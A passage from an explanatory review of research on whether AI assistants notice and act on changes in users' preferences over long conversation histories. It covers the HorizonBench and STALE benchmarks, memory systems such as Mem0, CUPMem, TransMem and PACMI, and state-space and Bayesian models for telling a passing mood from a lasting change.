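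One simulated user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup in September, she finds comfort in stories and imagery and asks the assistant to keep to that style. By November, a series of life events has changed this preference to step-by-step plans. In December, she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a boost of confidence. The test offers five replies:

- an imagined scene of her walking to City Hall at dawn, which fits her old preference
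- a three-step plan for the debate, which is the right answer
- a series of reflective questions
- a list of quick tips
- a few words of empathy

All five answers would suit the situation, so the model must choose based on the user's current preference. HorizonBench contains 4,245 such questions; 59% concern changed preferences and 41% unchanged ones. When a preference has changed and the user expressed the old one earlier, one of the wrong answers matches the old preference. Li and colleagues can therefore count how often a model's wrong answer matches the outdated preference.

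The benchmark was also meant to exclude questions that a model could answer without knowing the user. Five models tried each candidate question without the full history, and a question stayed in only if all five got it wrong. Of 45,006 candidates, 9.4% remained.

### The results from 25 models

The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and the average was 26.3%. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing, which is possible because the filter removed the questions whose right answer looked attractive without the history.

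Li and colleagues report two signs that models fail to update. On average, 29.2% of wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. The models were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.2). All 25 models showed both patterns.

The patterns are consistent but small. If about three quarters of answers on changed preferences are wrong, an excess of 4.2 percentage points is only about three answers in every hundred. A model that remembered every original preference and never updated any would get all the unchanged questions right and all the changed ones wrong. The 25 models averaged 27.9% on unchanged preferences and 25.1% on changed ones, so most of the difficulty comes from something other than failing to update, such as finding the relevant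 conversations or matching a preference to a reply.

The excess of outdated answers also depends on which model wrote the questions.

| Model that wrote the questions | Questions | Share of wrong answers that chose the old preference | Accuracy gap between changed and unchanged preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 981 | 38.2% | 2.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,052 | 25.7% | 2.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,212 | 24.6% | 2.5 points |

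Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote three quarters of the benchmark's questions, and on those questions the average rate is almost exactly what evenly spread errors would produce. The accuracy gap is the more reliable of the two signs because it is about the same for all three question authors.

The filter may hide part of the effect. It keeps questions on which a model without the history favors a wrong answer over the right one. If that wrong answer is not the old preference, it will draw errors away from the old preference. When Li and colleagues kept every question that at least three of the five models had failed, average accuracy was 38.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%. The old preference then accounted for 54.3% of wrong answers, although the accuracy gap was still only 2.5 points. The headline score of 52.8% comes from questions selected to be difficult, so it is a poor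 measure of how often an assistant would fail its users.

Other variations made little difference to accuracy. In one, the histories were shorter and the user had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks. Accuracy was 31.4% on unchanged preferences and 25.7% on changed ones. In another, Li and colleagues rewrote the conversations so that users stated their preferences clearly, which raised average accuracy from 27.0% to 27.9%. Making the preferences barely visible lowered it to 26.4%.

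More evidence of the new preference did not reliably help either. On the questions o3 wrote, models scored 20.8% when the history expressed the new preference more often than the old one, and 34.4% when it expressed the old one more often. The filter might partly explain this. Its five models saw part of the history, so a question with plenty of recent evidence would pass the filter only if it was hard for some other reason.

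Searching the history for the ten turns most similar to the question lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to about 40–42%. A conversation about a fire or an award does not mention how the user likes to receive emotional support, so a search for that preference tends to miss the conversation. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than a random draw of the same size would.

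### Whether the questions have a right answer

A life event rarely determines a single new preference, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings of the conversation. To check this, Li and colleagues took 60 questions and showed three annotators the user's old preference and what the user said about the life event. The annotators chose which of five values described the user afterwards. A majority agreed with the benchmark on 86.7% of the questions, and all three agreed with it on 70%.

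Most answers can therefore be recovered, but even a careful reader would disagree with some. The annotators also had an easier task than the models because they knew which preference was in question and were given the right conversation, so 86.7% is not a human score on the benchmark.

Disagreement over the right answer explains only part of the models' low scores. On the 42 questions where all three annotators agreed with the benchmark, the 25 models still averaged 29.9%.

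Real events are probably harder to interpret than HorizonBench's, which were written to justify particular new preferences. A new job may make one person want shorter answers and leave another's preferences unchanged. In the HorizonBench survey, large changes followed only a minority of events, so an assistant that scored well on the benchmark could still misjudge a real user.

The conversations also cover only some uses of an assistant. About three quarters of them are meant to be emotional support, shared storytelling or romantic interaction, to match how people use companion chatbots. Preferences in coding or research may be easier to recognise, or users may state them more often.

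### Newer models and a plain statement of the change

Li and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences. They compared three inputs, the first of which was the full history. The second contained only the conversations that expressed the old preference, described the life event or later expressed the new preference. The third added one sentence in which the user said the preference had changed and named the new one.

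| Input | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: chose the old preference | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: chose the old preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations cut the typical input from 117,000 tokens to 5,300 but did not improve accuracy, so the length of the history was not the models' main difficulty. Stating the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra (95% confidence interval 14.5 to 29.5) and 11 points for Gemini 4 Argon (3 to 19).

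This is better evidence of a failure to update than the averages over 25 models, because the questions and options stay the same and only the statement of the change differs. The errors also reflect the old preference more clearly, since with the full history it accounted for 41% of GPT-6 Astra's wrong answers and 53% of Gemini 4 Argon's, well above 25%.

For Gemini 4 Argon, however, part of the gain may not come from the information in the sentence. On the 195 questions that Li and colleagues used as a control, its accuracy rose from 57.9% to 68.2% when the user stated the change, and to 62.6% when the user instead mentioned clearing out an email inbox. Stating the change therefore raised accuracy only 5.6 points more than an irrelevant remark did. The irrelevant remark had almost no effect on GPT-6 Astra. A paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming it raised GPT-6 Astra's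 accuracy by 16.9 points, so word overlap between the sentence and the right answer can't explain most of its improvement.

The models did better when the user had later shown signs of the new preference. On the 109 questions where the life event was the only evidence, GPT-6 Astra scored 20.2% and Gemini 4 Argon 51.4%. On the other 91, they scored 35.2% and 65.9%. An assistant that misses the life event may therefore still notice the change after a few more conversations.

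Even after the user had stated the change, GPT-6 Astra chose a reply that didn't suit the new preference on about half the questions, and about a quarter of its answers still matched the old one. Ambiguous replies account for some of these errors. When the two models named the preference expressed in a single reply, they agreed with the benchmark about 82% of the time. But even on the 42 questions where all the annotators had agreed, GPT-6 Astra scored only 57.1% with the change stated, compared with 83.3% for Gemini 4 Argon.

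### Direct questions, false premises and ordinary requests

STALE separates knowing from acting by asking about each change in three ways. For the user with the broken leg, the tests look like this:

- **Direct question:** the model must say whether the user still cycles to work.
- **False premise:** the request says that the user cycles every day and asks for a maintenance plan for the bike. The model passes if it challenges this or acknowledges the injury.
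- **Ordinary request:** the user asks for a commuting plan for the week. The model must take the injury into account without any hint.

The benchmark has 400 scenarios. Half involve a change to a single attribute, and half involve a change that also affects other attributes. Each history contains 50 conversations and about 150,000 tokens, with a single conflict among unrelated material. The table shows the results for three of the models that Chao and colleagues tested.

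| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, same attribute | 92% | 76% | 35% |
| Direct question, spreading change | 69% | 42% | 9% |
| False premise, same attribute | 30% | 4% | 2% |
| False premise, spreading change | 14% | 3.5% | 2% |
| Ordinary request, same attribute | 71% | 39% | 29% |
| Ordinary request, spreading change | 55% | 23% | 17% |
| Average | 55.2% | 31.3% | 15.7% |

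Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified a change when asked about it directly. But when a request assumed the old situation, in most cases the model answered as if that situation still held, even though it only had to acknowledge the new one to pass.

An assistant can have a good reason to accept a request's premise, because the request is the newest evidence about the user. If someone who broke a leg months ago says they cycle every day, the leg may have healed. Chao and colleagues dated each question so that the change should still apply, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Their requests also refer to "the user" in the third person, so the results may not apply exactly to someone talking about their own life. In practice, an assistant that has noticed a possible conflict could ask the user about it.

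The results for ordinary requests probably understate how well the best model does. A language model judged the answers, and Chao and colleagues compared 240 of its verdicts with human ones. The verdicts matched 95.8% of the time, but on ordinary requests the judge rejected 7 of the 42 answers that people accepted. If that error rate applied equally to all models, Gemini 3.1 Pro's true scores on ordinary requests would be about 85% and 66%, not far below its 92% and 69% on direct questions. For Qwen3.5-27B, the same correction gives about 47% and 28%, still far below its scores on direct questions. The gap on false premises hardly changes for either model.

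Some scenarios also require a debatable inference. In one, a user who has got used to life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in their boot during a spell of dry heat. The intended conclusion is that the user has moved away, but they could be on holiday. Experts reviewed every scenario, but they saw the explanation of the conflict next to the messages, which makes an obscure link seem more obvious.

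There are few results from newer models. *The Memory Trust Gap*, published in September 2026, still cites 55.2% as the best score on STALE, although Google has since released Gemini 4. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months* presents another benchmark, Memora, in which information about a user changes over weeks and months. Genies found that recalling facts was easier than keeping a current picture of the user. Its follow-up checks included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

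### Why recognising a change does not ensure acting on it

A direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work, identifies the belief that may be out of date. If the user instead asks for a commuting plan, the model has to infer that the plan depends on how the user travels, retrieve the earlier mention of cycling, connect it with the broken leg and suggest another way to travel. If it misses any of these steps, it may give a plan that would have suited the user before the injury.

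The wording of a request also affects which evidence the model uses. Chao and colleagues measured attention in two Qwen3.5 models. The models attended to both the old and the new conversation when processing the question, but attended little to the old conversation when processing the new one. This suggests that they weighed the conflicting evidence when the question arrived, rather than resolving the conflict when they read the new message. Correct answers to ordinary requests tended to come with more attention to the new conversation. A request that assumes the old situation could shift the balance toward the old conversation, though attention patterns from up to 20 examples per group do not prove that this causes the errors.

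A model may also detect that a preference is in doubt and still act on it by default. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on simulated conversations in which a preference was established, uncertain or revised. A response could act on the stated preference, ask for more information, check whether the preference still held, offer several options, or adjust to the new evidence. Human annotators chose the response that acted directly on the preference 90.4% of the time when the preference was established, but 6.2% when it had been revised.

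When the preference had changed, the models picked an acceptable response from four options 83.5% of the time but wrote one only 47.9% of the time. Two of the four options were acceptable, so guessing would score 50%. A model that recognised the right approach in two thirds of cases and guessed in the rest would score about 83%. The models were therefore better at recognising an acceptable response than at writing one, but by less than the difference between the two percentages.

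Choosing the approach was the main obstacle. When Dey and colleagues told the models which approach to take, the models followed it 95% of the time. When the models had to choose for themselves, they mostly acted on a stated preference in 52% of their responses after a revision. People also classified the failures after a revision, and acting on outdated evidence was the most common type, though it made up only 25.1% of them.

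In HorizonBench and PersonaMem, models also choose among ready-made responses. If Dey and colleagues' results apply to these tasks too, models would do worse when writing their own responses than they do on these benchmarks.

Dey and colleagues also looked for the missing step inside four small open models. A simple classifier used a model's internal activity to identify whether the preference was established, uncertain or revised, and was right 80.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. But removing or strengthening the signal the classifier found did not significantly change the model's responses. The models apparently represented the state of the preference without using that signal to choose a response, although they might have used the same information in another form.

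Better instructions did little to close the gap. Giving the models an accurate record of the user's preferences had almost no effect. Examples of good responses raised the share of acceptable responses by 4.7 points after the user revised a preference, but lowered it by 3.4 points when the preference was established. The models had become more cautious in general, whether or not caution was appropriate.

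Training worked better. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, raised the average share of acceptable responses from 48.0% to 55.5% in the four small models. Dey and colleagues then also rewarded the model when its internal choice of approach matched the one people had chosen for each state of the preference, which raised the share to 65.5%. The improvement carried over to simulated users not used in training, but the added reward requires labels showing whether each preference is established, uncertain or revised, which real conversations lack.

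## Replacing outdated preferences in an assistant's memory

Rereading months of conversation before every answer is slow and expensive, so many assistants use a memory system that saves short notes about the user and adds a few to the prompt when they seem relevant. Most of these systems store their notes in words, unlike PAMU, which keeps running averages of a user's style.

Most of the memory systems that researchers have tested leave outdated notes in place after a user's preferences change. A memory system could in principle reconcile old and new evidence once, when the new evidence arrives, while a model that reads the whole history has to do so every time the user asks something.

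### One preference from conversation to answer

Suppose a user tells an assistant in March that they like long explanations because they have free evenings to read. In September they mention a new job that takes up their evenings. In October they ask the assistant to explain how pensions work. A typical memory system handles this in five steps:

1. **Extraction:** a language model reads the March conversation and writes the note "prefers detailed explanations".
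2. **Storage:** the system saves the note with its date and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. **Update:** in September, the system writes a note about the job, looks up similar notes and asks a language model whether any of them need changing.
4. **Retrieval:** in October, the system searches for notes that resemble the question about pensions.
5. **Use:** the model answers with those notes in its prompt.

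The outdated note can survive in several ways.

| Step | How the outdated note survives |
|---|---|
| Extraction | The system saves "has a new job" but not that the user's evenings are now full |
| Update | The search finds notes about work and misses the one about explanations, or finds it and the model sees no contradiction |
| Retrieval | The user asks for an explanation, so the March note matches the question better than the September one |
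| Use | Both notes reach the prompt and the model follows the older one |

A new job doesn't always change what someone wants, so the best outcome in September would be to mark the March note as doubtful. A system that can only keep or delete notes can't do that.

### Why similarity search misses the change

Li and colleagues tested retrieval on the 2,484 HorizonBench questions about changed preferences, replacing each user's full history with ten turns. One method, BM25, ranks turns by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Two others compare embeddings, and a fourth takes the ten most recent turns. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

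| Model | Full history | BM25 | Smaller embeddings | Larger embeddings | Most recent turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.1 | 42.2 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.3 | 27.5 | 24.8 | 25.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o | 24.1 | 17.5 | 17.8 | 18.0 | 15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5 | 16.3 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.3 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 17.5 | 14.1 |

All four methods lowered every model's score. Guessing would score 20%, so the results for the two Claude models, which scored highest, are the most informative. For Claude Opus 4.5, searching was no better than taking the latest ten turns. The two embedding methods chose largely different turns, yet their scores differed by at most 0.8 percentage points, which suggests that neither found the decisive evidence.

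The benchmark's records confirm this. People rarely mention the affected preference when they describe a life event, so BM25 found the conversation about the event for only 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% for a random draw. It found a statement of the current preference for 35.9% of questions, compared with 31.4% for a random draw. The old preference accounted for 37–47% of wrong answers with retrieval, compared with about 30% with the full history.

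If a language model writes notes in advance, there is no need to search the raw conversations, but the model still has to work out what an event means. Li and colleagues tested Mem0, a memory system that extracts notes as conversations arrive. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with Mem0's notes and 19.3% with the full history. Both scores are about what guessing would produce, so they don't show whether Mem0 helps. GPT-4.1 was also one of the five models used to filter the questions, which probably lowered both scores.

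A second, more informative experiment used 200 questions. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read only the relevant conversations and wrote up to 400 words of notes. They were told to record any preference that had changed and why. They then answered from the notes and the current conversation. GPT-6 Astra scored 21.5% with the notes and 27.0% when it read the conversations directly, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 42.0% with the notes and 58.0% directly. Gemini 4 Argon also chose the old preference more often with the notes, in 31.5% of its answers compared with 23.5%.

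A note therefore preserves the model's interpretation at the time of writing. If the model records an award but not how it affected the user, the details that might have revealed that effect are gone by the time the question arrives.

### Old and new notes side by side

Chao and colleagues ran five existing memory systems on STALE, their benchmark of changes that users imply but never state. All five used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that scored 8.7% without a memory system. LightMem raised this to 17.8%. The other four, including Mem0, scored between 5.1% and 8.3%.

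The team then traced how LightMem handled each change. When the new evidence arrived, LightMem looked up the three most similar notes, which included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases. It marked only 3.3% of those outdated notes for updating, so it detected the conflict in about 2% of all cases. Afterwards, both the old and new notes remained in its memory.

| Request | New evidence among the 20 retrieved notes | Old evidence ranked first | Wrong answer even though the new evidence was there |
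|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question about the old belief | 77.5% | 88.2% | 56.1% |
| Request that assumes the old belief | 77.5% | 84.5% | 99.0% |
| Ordinary request | 67.8% | 25.5% | 78.6% |

In one test, a user based in Seattle later mentioned setting up utilities at a new address in Austin. When asked whether the user still lived in Seattle, the model answered that they had moved. But when a request assumed that the user lived in Seattle, the old note about Seattle ranked first, the best note about Austin ranked tenth, and the model gave advice about Seattle.

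Ranking cannot explain all the failures, because the model also failed most ordinary requests, for which the old note seldom ranked first. Some of the failures are probably due to GPT-4o-mini itself, since it did badly even when given both conversations.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured how much an old note reduces accuracy when the new one is also present. They gave two models four numbered statements and explained that a higher-numbered statement replaces a conflicting lower-numbered one. When the statements were the newest fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and in every new error the model gave the outdated answer.

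The experiment probably overstates the effect for preferences, because its "new" facts were invented and often contradicted common knowledge, such as who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. The outdated answer was therefore often one the model had already learned in training, which would not be true of one person's taste in explanations.

Retrieving more notes doesn't reliably solve the problem either. When Poikarayil and colleagues increased the retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens in a related test, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, even though the newest fact was present every time.

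### Changes that users state outright

Outdated notes also cause errors when users say plainly what has changed. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) tests this with the Memora benchmark, which simulates ten people over a week, a month or a quarter. In the quarterly version, each person has an average of 1,991 conversations, and about 1,170 of these add, update or delete something the assistant should know. Updates and deletions make up 37% of these changes.

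Memora's score gives credit for valid information and subtracts a penalty for outdated information:

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F)), where λ = n_F/(n_P + n_F).

P is the share of the n_P required items that the answer includes, and F is the share of the n_F outdated items that it avoids. Suppose a book recommendation must reflect one current preference and avoid one old one, so λ is 0.5. An answer that reflects both preferences has P = 1 and F = 0 and scores 0.5. Checking only for the current preference would give it a score of 1.

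On three tasks worth up to 300 points combined, six memory systems lost an average of 18 points for outdated information in the weekly version and 29 in the quarterly one. Their credit for valid information fell from 147 points to 103. The penalty therefore equaled about an eighth of their credit after a week and more than a quarter after three months. As a memory grows, it holds more outdated facts that a search can retrieve.

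The problem is most serious for recommendations, the task that depends most on preferences. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 wrong recommendations from the best memory system for that task and traced 16 of them to outdated notes. For example, the system suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. In the other two tasks, which tested recall and reasoning, most errors came from incomplete retrieval.

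Models without a memory system made better recommendations in the quarterly version, even though the full history did not fit in their prompts. They scored 44–53 out of 100, compared with 34–46 for the six memory systems. This doesn't show that memory systems make recommendations worse, because all six used GPT-4o-mini and most of the models without one were much stronger.

### Deciding when the new evidence arrives

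Chao and colleagues designed CUPMem, a prototype, to resolve conflicts before a question arrives. It works as follows:

1. A language model extracts statements about the user's current situation and files each one under one of 33 categories in ten areas, such as location, health and stable preferences.
2. The system compares each statement with existing notes in the same category and adds, refines or replaces a note, or does nothing.
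3. It looks for older notes that the change might affect. It searches the areas that the new evidence concerns, then related areas that a language model predicts, and finally a limited number of notes from everywhere else.
4. A language model decides whether to keep each of these notes, retire it, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown.
5. When a question arrives, the system checks whether it assumes something that the notes no longer support, and answers from the active notes.

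The third step can find notes that similarity search misses. A note about a broken leg has little in common with one about cycling to work, but a language model can predict that an injury affects transport and search for notes on that topic. In the pension example, the same step could use the new job to find the note about explanations.

The STALE results in the table are averages over changes to a single attribute and changes that spread to another attribute. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the full history and had no memory system.

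| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 20% | 0% | 6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37% | 1% | 16% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90% | 77% | 38% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 22% | 63% | 55.2% |

The gain is large but uneven, and it comes from the memory system, because the underlying model is the same. CUPMem does best when a question mentions the old belief, which gives the final check something to test. It scored well below Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary requests, which are the closest to everyday use. These requests don't mention the old belief, so the system must first work out which notes matter.

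STALE does not measure how often a system discards notes that are still valid. All its questions concern beliefs that have changed, so a system that doubted every stored note would pass the direct questions and the ones with false premises. Nobody has reported how often CUPMem makes this error. To measure it, STALE would also need questions about unchanged preferences, like those in HorizonBench.

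Chao and colleagues also created both the benchmark and the system. They fixed the categories before testing and did not use the benchmark's questions to build them, but they designed the system around the kinds of conflict in the benchmark.

The result is weaker evidence about preferences than about other facts, because only three of the 33 categories are for stable preferences, and all three can hold several values at once. A new home address replaces the old one, but a new taste for fiction can coexist with a taste for biography, so the model has to judge whether the older note still holds. CUPMem also costs about $0.37 to process and test one history of 50 conversations, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

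### Recording the change and what depends on it

*TRANSMEM* (2026) describes TransMem, a system that records changes in a user's preferences. Suppose a user who preferred short solo workouts joins a hiking group and comes to prefer long, sociable outings. TransMem keeps ordinary notes about both and adds a transition record with the old preference, the new one, the type of change, the reason and the date it took effect. To answer a question, it searches for relevant notes, then follows transition records from the subjects of those notes. This way, it can find the hiking group even if the search returns only the solo workouts.

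TransMem was more accurate overall than the other memory systems on the PersonaMem benchmark. With histories of about 120,000 tokens, it scored 48.0% with a small Qwen model and 64.7% with a larger one. The next best systems scored 46.3% and 61.6%.

TransMem led the next best system by about five points with either model on questions that required applying preferences to new situations. It gained little or nothing on questions about the user's latest preference. On those, it scored 56.8% with the small model, against 56.6% for plain similarity search, and 69.2% with the larger model, slightly below the 70.5% of a rival called Zep. Transition records thus seem to help a model use information about a user more than they help it identify the current preference.

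TransMem also relies on similarity to detect changes. It treats a message as a possible change only if the message resembles an existing topic but mentions different things. After it collects several such messages, a language model compares them with older notes selected for their relevance to those messages. A user who says they now prefer hiking would probably trigger this process, but one who mentions a new job might not, because that message could start a new topic and never be compared with the note about explanations.

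Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, instead record which notes depend on which. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the system marks the old address as superseded and reconsiders restaurant suggestions and travel plans that relied on it. Each note has one of four states: active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. In the pension example, a link from "has free evenings" to "prefers detailed explanations" would let the system mark the second note as "needs verification" because of the new job. The assistant could then check the note before relying on it.

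On a test with 300 questions, PACMI answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. In ablations, which removed one part at a time, the dependency links contributed little to this result. Without them, PACMI made 11 errors instead of three, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Removing the step that checks each question for outdated assumptions increased errors from three to 50 on the 100 questions that contained such an assumption. A simplified version of CUPMem, with neither that check nor the search of related areas, answered 43% of those 100 questions correctly.

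The links could make little difference in this test because each case had only six older notes and the prompt had room for five, so the prompt usually included the new evidence anyway. The dependency links also came with the test data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that inferring them from raw conversations is an unsolved problem. Similarity search fails at much the same problem, which is recognizing that free evenings and long explanations are connected.

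### Overwriting or keeping a dated history

CUPMem, TransMem and PACMI all keep the old preference in some form. The simpler alternative is to overwrite it. Wang and colleagues tested a system in which a language model rewrites notes in place. It correctly answered every question about the user's current situation but only 42% of questions about the past, because it had overwritten the earlier values. PACMI and most of the other systems answered all the questions about the past correctly.

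The stronger argument for keeping a history of old preferences is that the system may be wrong about a change, since an assistant may seldom need to recall what someone used to like. Suppose life events put 100 stored preferences in doubt, and 20 of them have changed. A detector that catches 80% of the changes and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will retire 16 outdated preferences and eight valid ones, so one retirement in three is a mistake.

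If the system overwrites its notes, it loses the eight valid preferences until the user expresses them again. This could take a long time, because most users give little feedback. A system that keeps dated notes can restore a preference as soon as the user shows that it still holds. It can also mark a doubtful preference as unknown and ask about it the next time it matters, which requires one short reply from the user.

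When an assistant keeps the history, old notes in the prompt can mislead the model. Labels help only partly. Poikarayil and colleagues numbered their statements and explained the numbering, but the smaller model still gave the outdated answer to more than half of the questions. A stronger model may be misled less often. When Wang and colleagues removed the validity states from PACMI, the share of retrieved notes that were outdated or doubtful rose from 34% to 56%, but accuracy fell only from 99% to 97%.

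The safest design is therefore to store retired preferences but keep them out of ordinary prompts, retrieving them only when the user asks about the past or new evidence suggests that an old preference has returned. If the user asks the assistant to forget a preference, however, the system should delete the old note and any transition record that repeats it, even though it can then no longer restore the preference. *TRANSMEM* recommends letting users inspect, correct and delete what a system stores about them.

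## Telling a passing mood from a lasting change

Suppose a user who has always liked detailed answers asks for short ones on Monday. The assistant should shorten Monday's answers whatever the reason. How it should answer next month depends on whether the request was a passing mood or the start of a lasting change. A single session looks the same in both cases, so even a memory system that can retire and restore notes needs a way to estimate which is more likely.

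### A stable level, a response to the situation and noise

Psychologists face the same problem in personality testing. Someone who scores high on an anxiety questionnaire may be an anxious person, or may have an exam that afternoon. Latent state-trait theory splits the score of person u in situation c into three parts:

y_(u,c) = τ_u + σ_(u,c) + ε_(u,c).

Here τ_u is the person's stable level, or trait, σ_(u,c) is their response to the situation, and ε_(u,c) is noise. Psychologists call σ the state, but a user's preference state also includes τ. A passing mood changes σ for a while, and a lasting change moves τ.

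To estimate the size of each part, researchers need at least two measurements on each of several occasions. Measurements from the same occasion share the stable level and the response to the situation, while measurements from different occasions share only the stable level. If scores correlate at 0.7 within an occasion and 0.4 between occasions, 40% of the variance is stable, 30% comes from the situation and 30% is noise. An assistant could similarly check whether a user's choices agree more often within a session than between sessions. If they do, something besides noise varies between sessions.

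### Why the Reddit data cannot settle how much is mood

Harry and colleagues applied the theory to Chameleon, a dataset with three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, each post in a different forum. They extracted features from each post twice, once with a word-counting program and once with a language model. GPT-4o then used each set of features to fill in questionnaires on personality, values, motivation and risk as if it had written the post, which gave 26 scores. With the word-counting method, 26% of the variance was between people and 74% was within the same person. With the language-model method, the split was 28% and 72%.

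The within-person share includes both the response to the situation and noise. *Personas Are Not People*, which has two authors in common with the original paper, recalculated the split for five personality traits, correcting for having only three posts per user. The between-person share fell from about 26% to about 1%.

The drop occurs because the average of three posts still contains a third of the noise variance of a single post. If the scores were pure noise with a variance of 1, users' averages would have a variance of 1/3. Treating this as real differences would attribute (1/3)/(1/3 + 1), or 25%, of the variance to differences between people. The original estimate of 26% is barely higher. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that their method inflates the share between people, but they argue that pure noise would have given more varied results across the 26 scores. With this many users,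 however, pure noise would put all 26 estimates close to 25%.

Their other results suggest that most of the rest is noise. When the two methods scored the same post on the same trait, the scores correlated at only 0.06 on average. If the methods' errors are independent, the stable level and the situation together explain about 6% of the variance. Harry and colleagues attribute the low correlation to differences in calibration, but differences in scale or average level do not lower a correlation.

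Some of the variation is a real response to the situation. For example, posts in a forum about suicide scored higher on neuroticism than posts in a general forum, and both methods confirmed all five differences of this kind that the team had predicted. But Chameleon does not show that three quarters of what people express is a passing state. It also measures personality in public posts, which differs from what a person wants from an assistant.

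### A slow part and a fast part

A tracker can still use the same split without knowing the exact shares. It models the preference as the sum of a slow part s, which drifts and stays where it ends up, and a fast part f, which returns to zero:

s_t = s_(t−1) + w_t,

f_t = ρ·f_(t−1) + v_t,

y_t = s_t + f_t + ε_t.

The terms w_t and v_t are random steps, y_t is the observed signal and ε_t is its noise. The constant ρ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the fast part that survives to the next session. The forecast for k sessions ahead is

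s_t + ρ^k·f_t,

so the mood counts in the forecast for tomorrow but hardly at all in the one for next month. A Kalman filter with a single drifting number gives the same forecast for both. Koren's timeSVD++ has a simple fast part in its day-specific term, which lasts exactly one day.

A Kalman filter with a slow part and a fast part divides each forecast error between them according to how uncertain its estimate of each part is. Suppose the variance is 0.1 for the slow part, 0.4 for the fast part and 0.5 for noise. If a signal is one point above the forecast, the filter adds 0.1 to the slow part and 0.4 to the fast part, and attributes the rest to noise. The table shows what happens if the signal stays one point above the user's old level, with ρ = 0.5 and a slow part that drifts with a variance of 0.01 per session.

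| Sessions at the new level | Slow part | Fast part | Forecast for the next session | Forecast for ten sessions later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

After five sessions, the filter has moved its long-term estimate less than a third of the way. This is sensible if people's usual preferences rarely change much, but slow if the user has just started a new job.

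Separating slow changes from fast ones also means choosing a timescale. At ρ = 0.5, a mood loses half its strength by the next session, but at ρ = 0.99 this takes 69 sessions, which a user would reasonably call a change of taste. One person's record is usually too short to estimate ρ, so developers would have to estimate it from many users.

### How many contrary sessions it takes

Sudden changes are easier to handle by treating a passing mood and a lasting change as competing explanations. Suppose that when a user first acts against their usual preference, the assistant starts with a 5% probability of a lasting change and a 20% probability of a passing mood. While either is in effect, the user acts against the old preference in 90% of sessions. A mood has a 50% chance of continuing into the next session, while a lasting change always continues.

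The first contrary session is equally likely under a passing mood or a lasting change, so the odds remain 5 to 20, or 1 to 4. Each further contrary session doubles the odds in favour of lasting change, because a mood has only an even chance of lasting from one session to the next.

The third column of the table compares only these two explanations. The last column also allows for users who have not changed, or whose mood has ended, but who still act against their usual preference by chance in 20% of sessions.

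| Contrary sessions in a row | Odds of lasting change to mood | Share for lasting change against mood | Probability of lasting change, allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% | 12% |
| 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% | 24% |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 74% |

A return to the old behaviour is more informative than another contrary session. If the fourth session matches the old behaviour, the probability of lasting change falls from 40% to 11%. Raising a change detector's alarm threshold also makes it wait for a longer run of contrary sessions, but the threshold alone doesn't estimate how likely the old preference is to return.

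The starting probabilities are invented, and they strongly affect the result. If moods and lasting changes were equally common, the probability of a lasting change would be 50% after a single session. The HorizonBench survey gives a rough upper limit on how often life events cause large changes, but no estimate of how common moods are.

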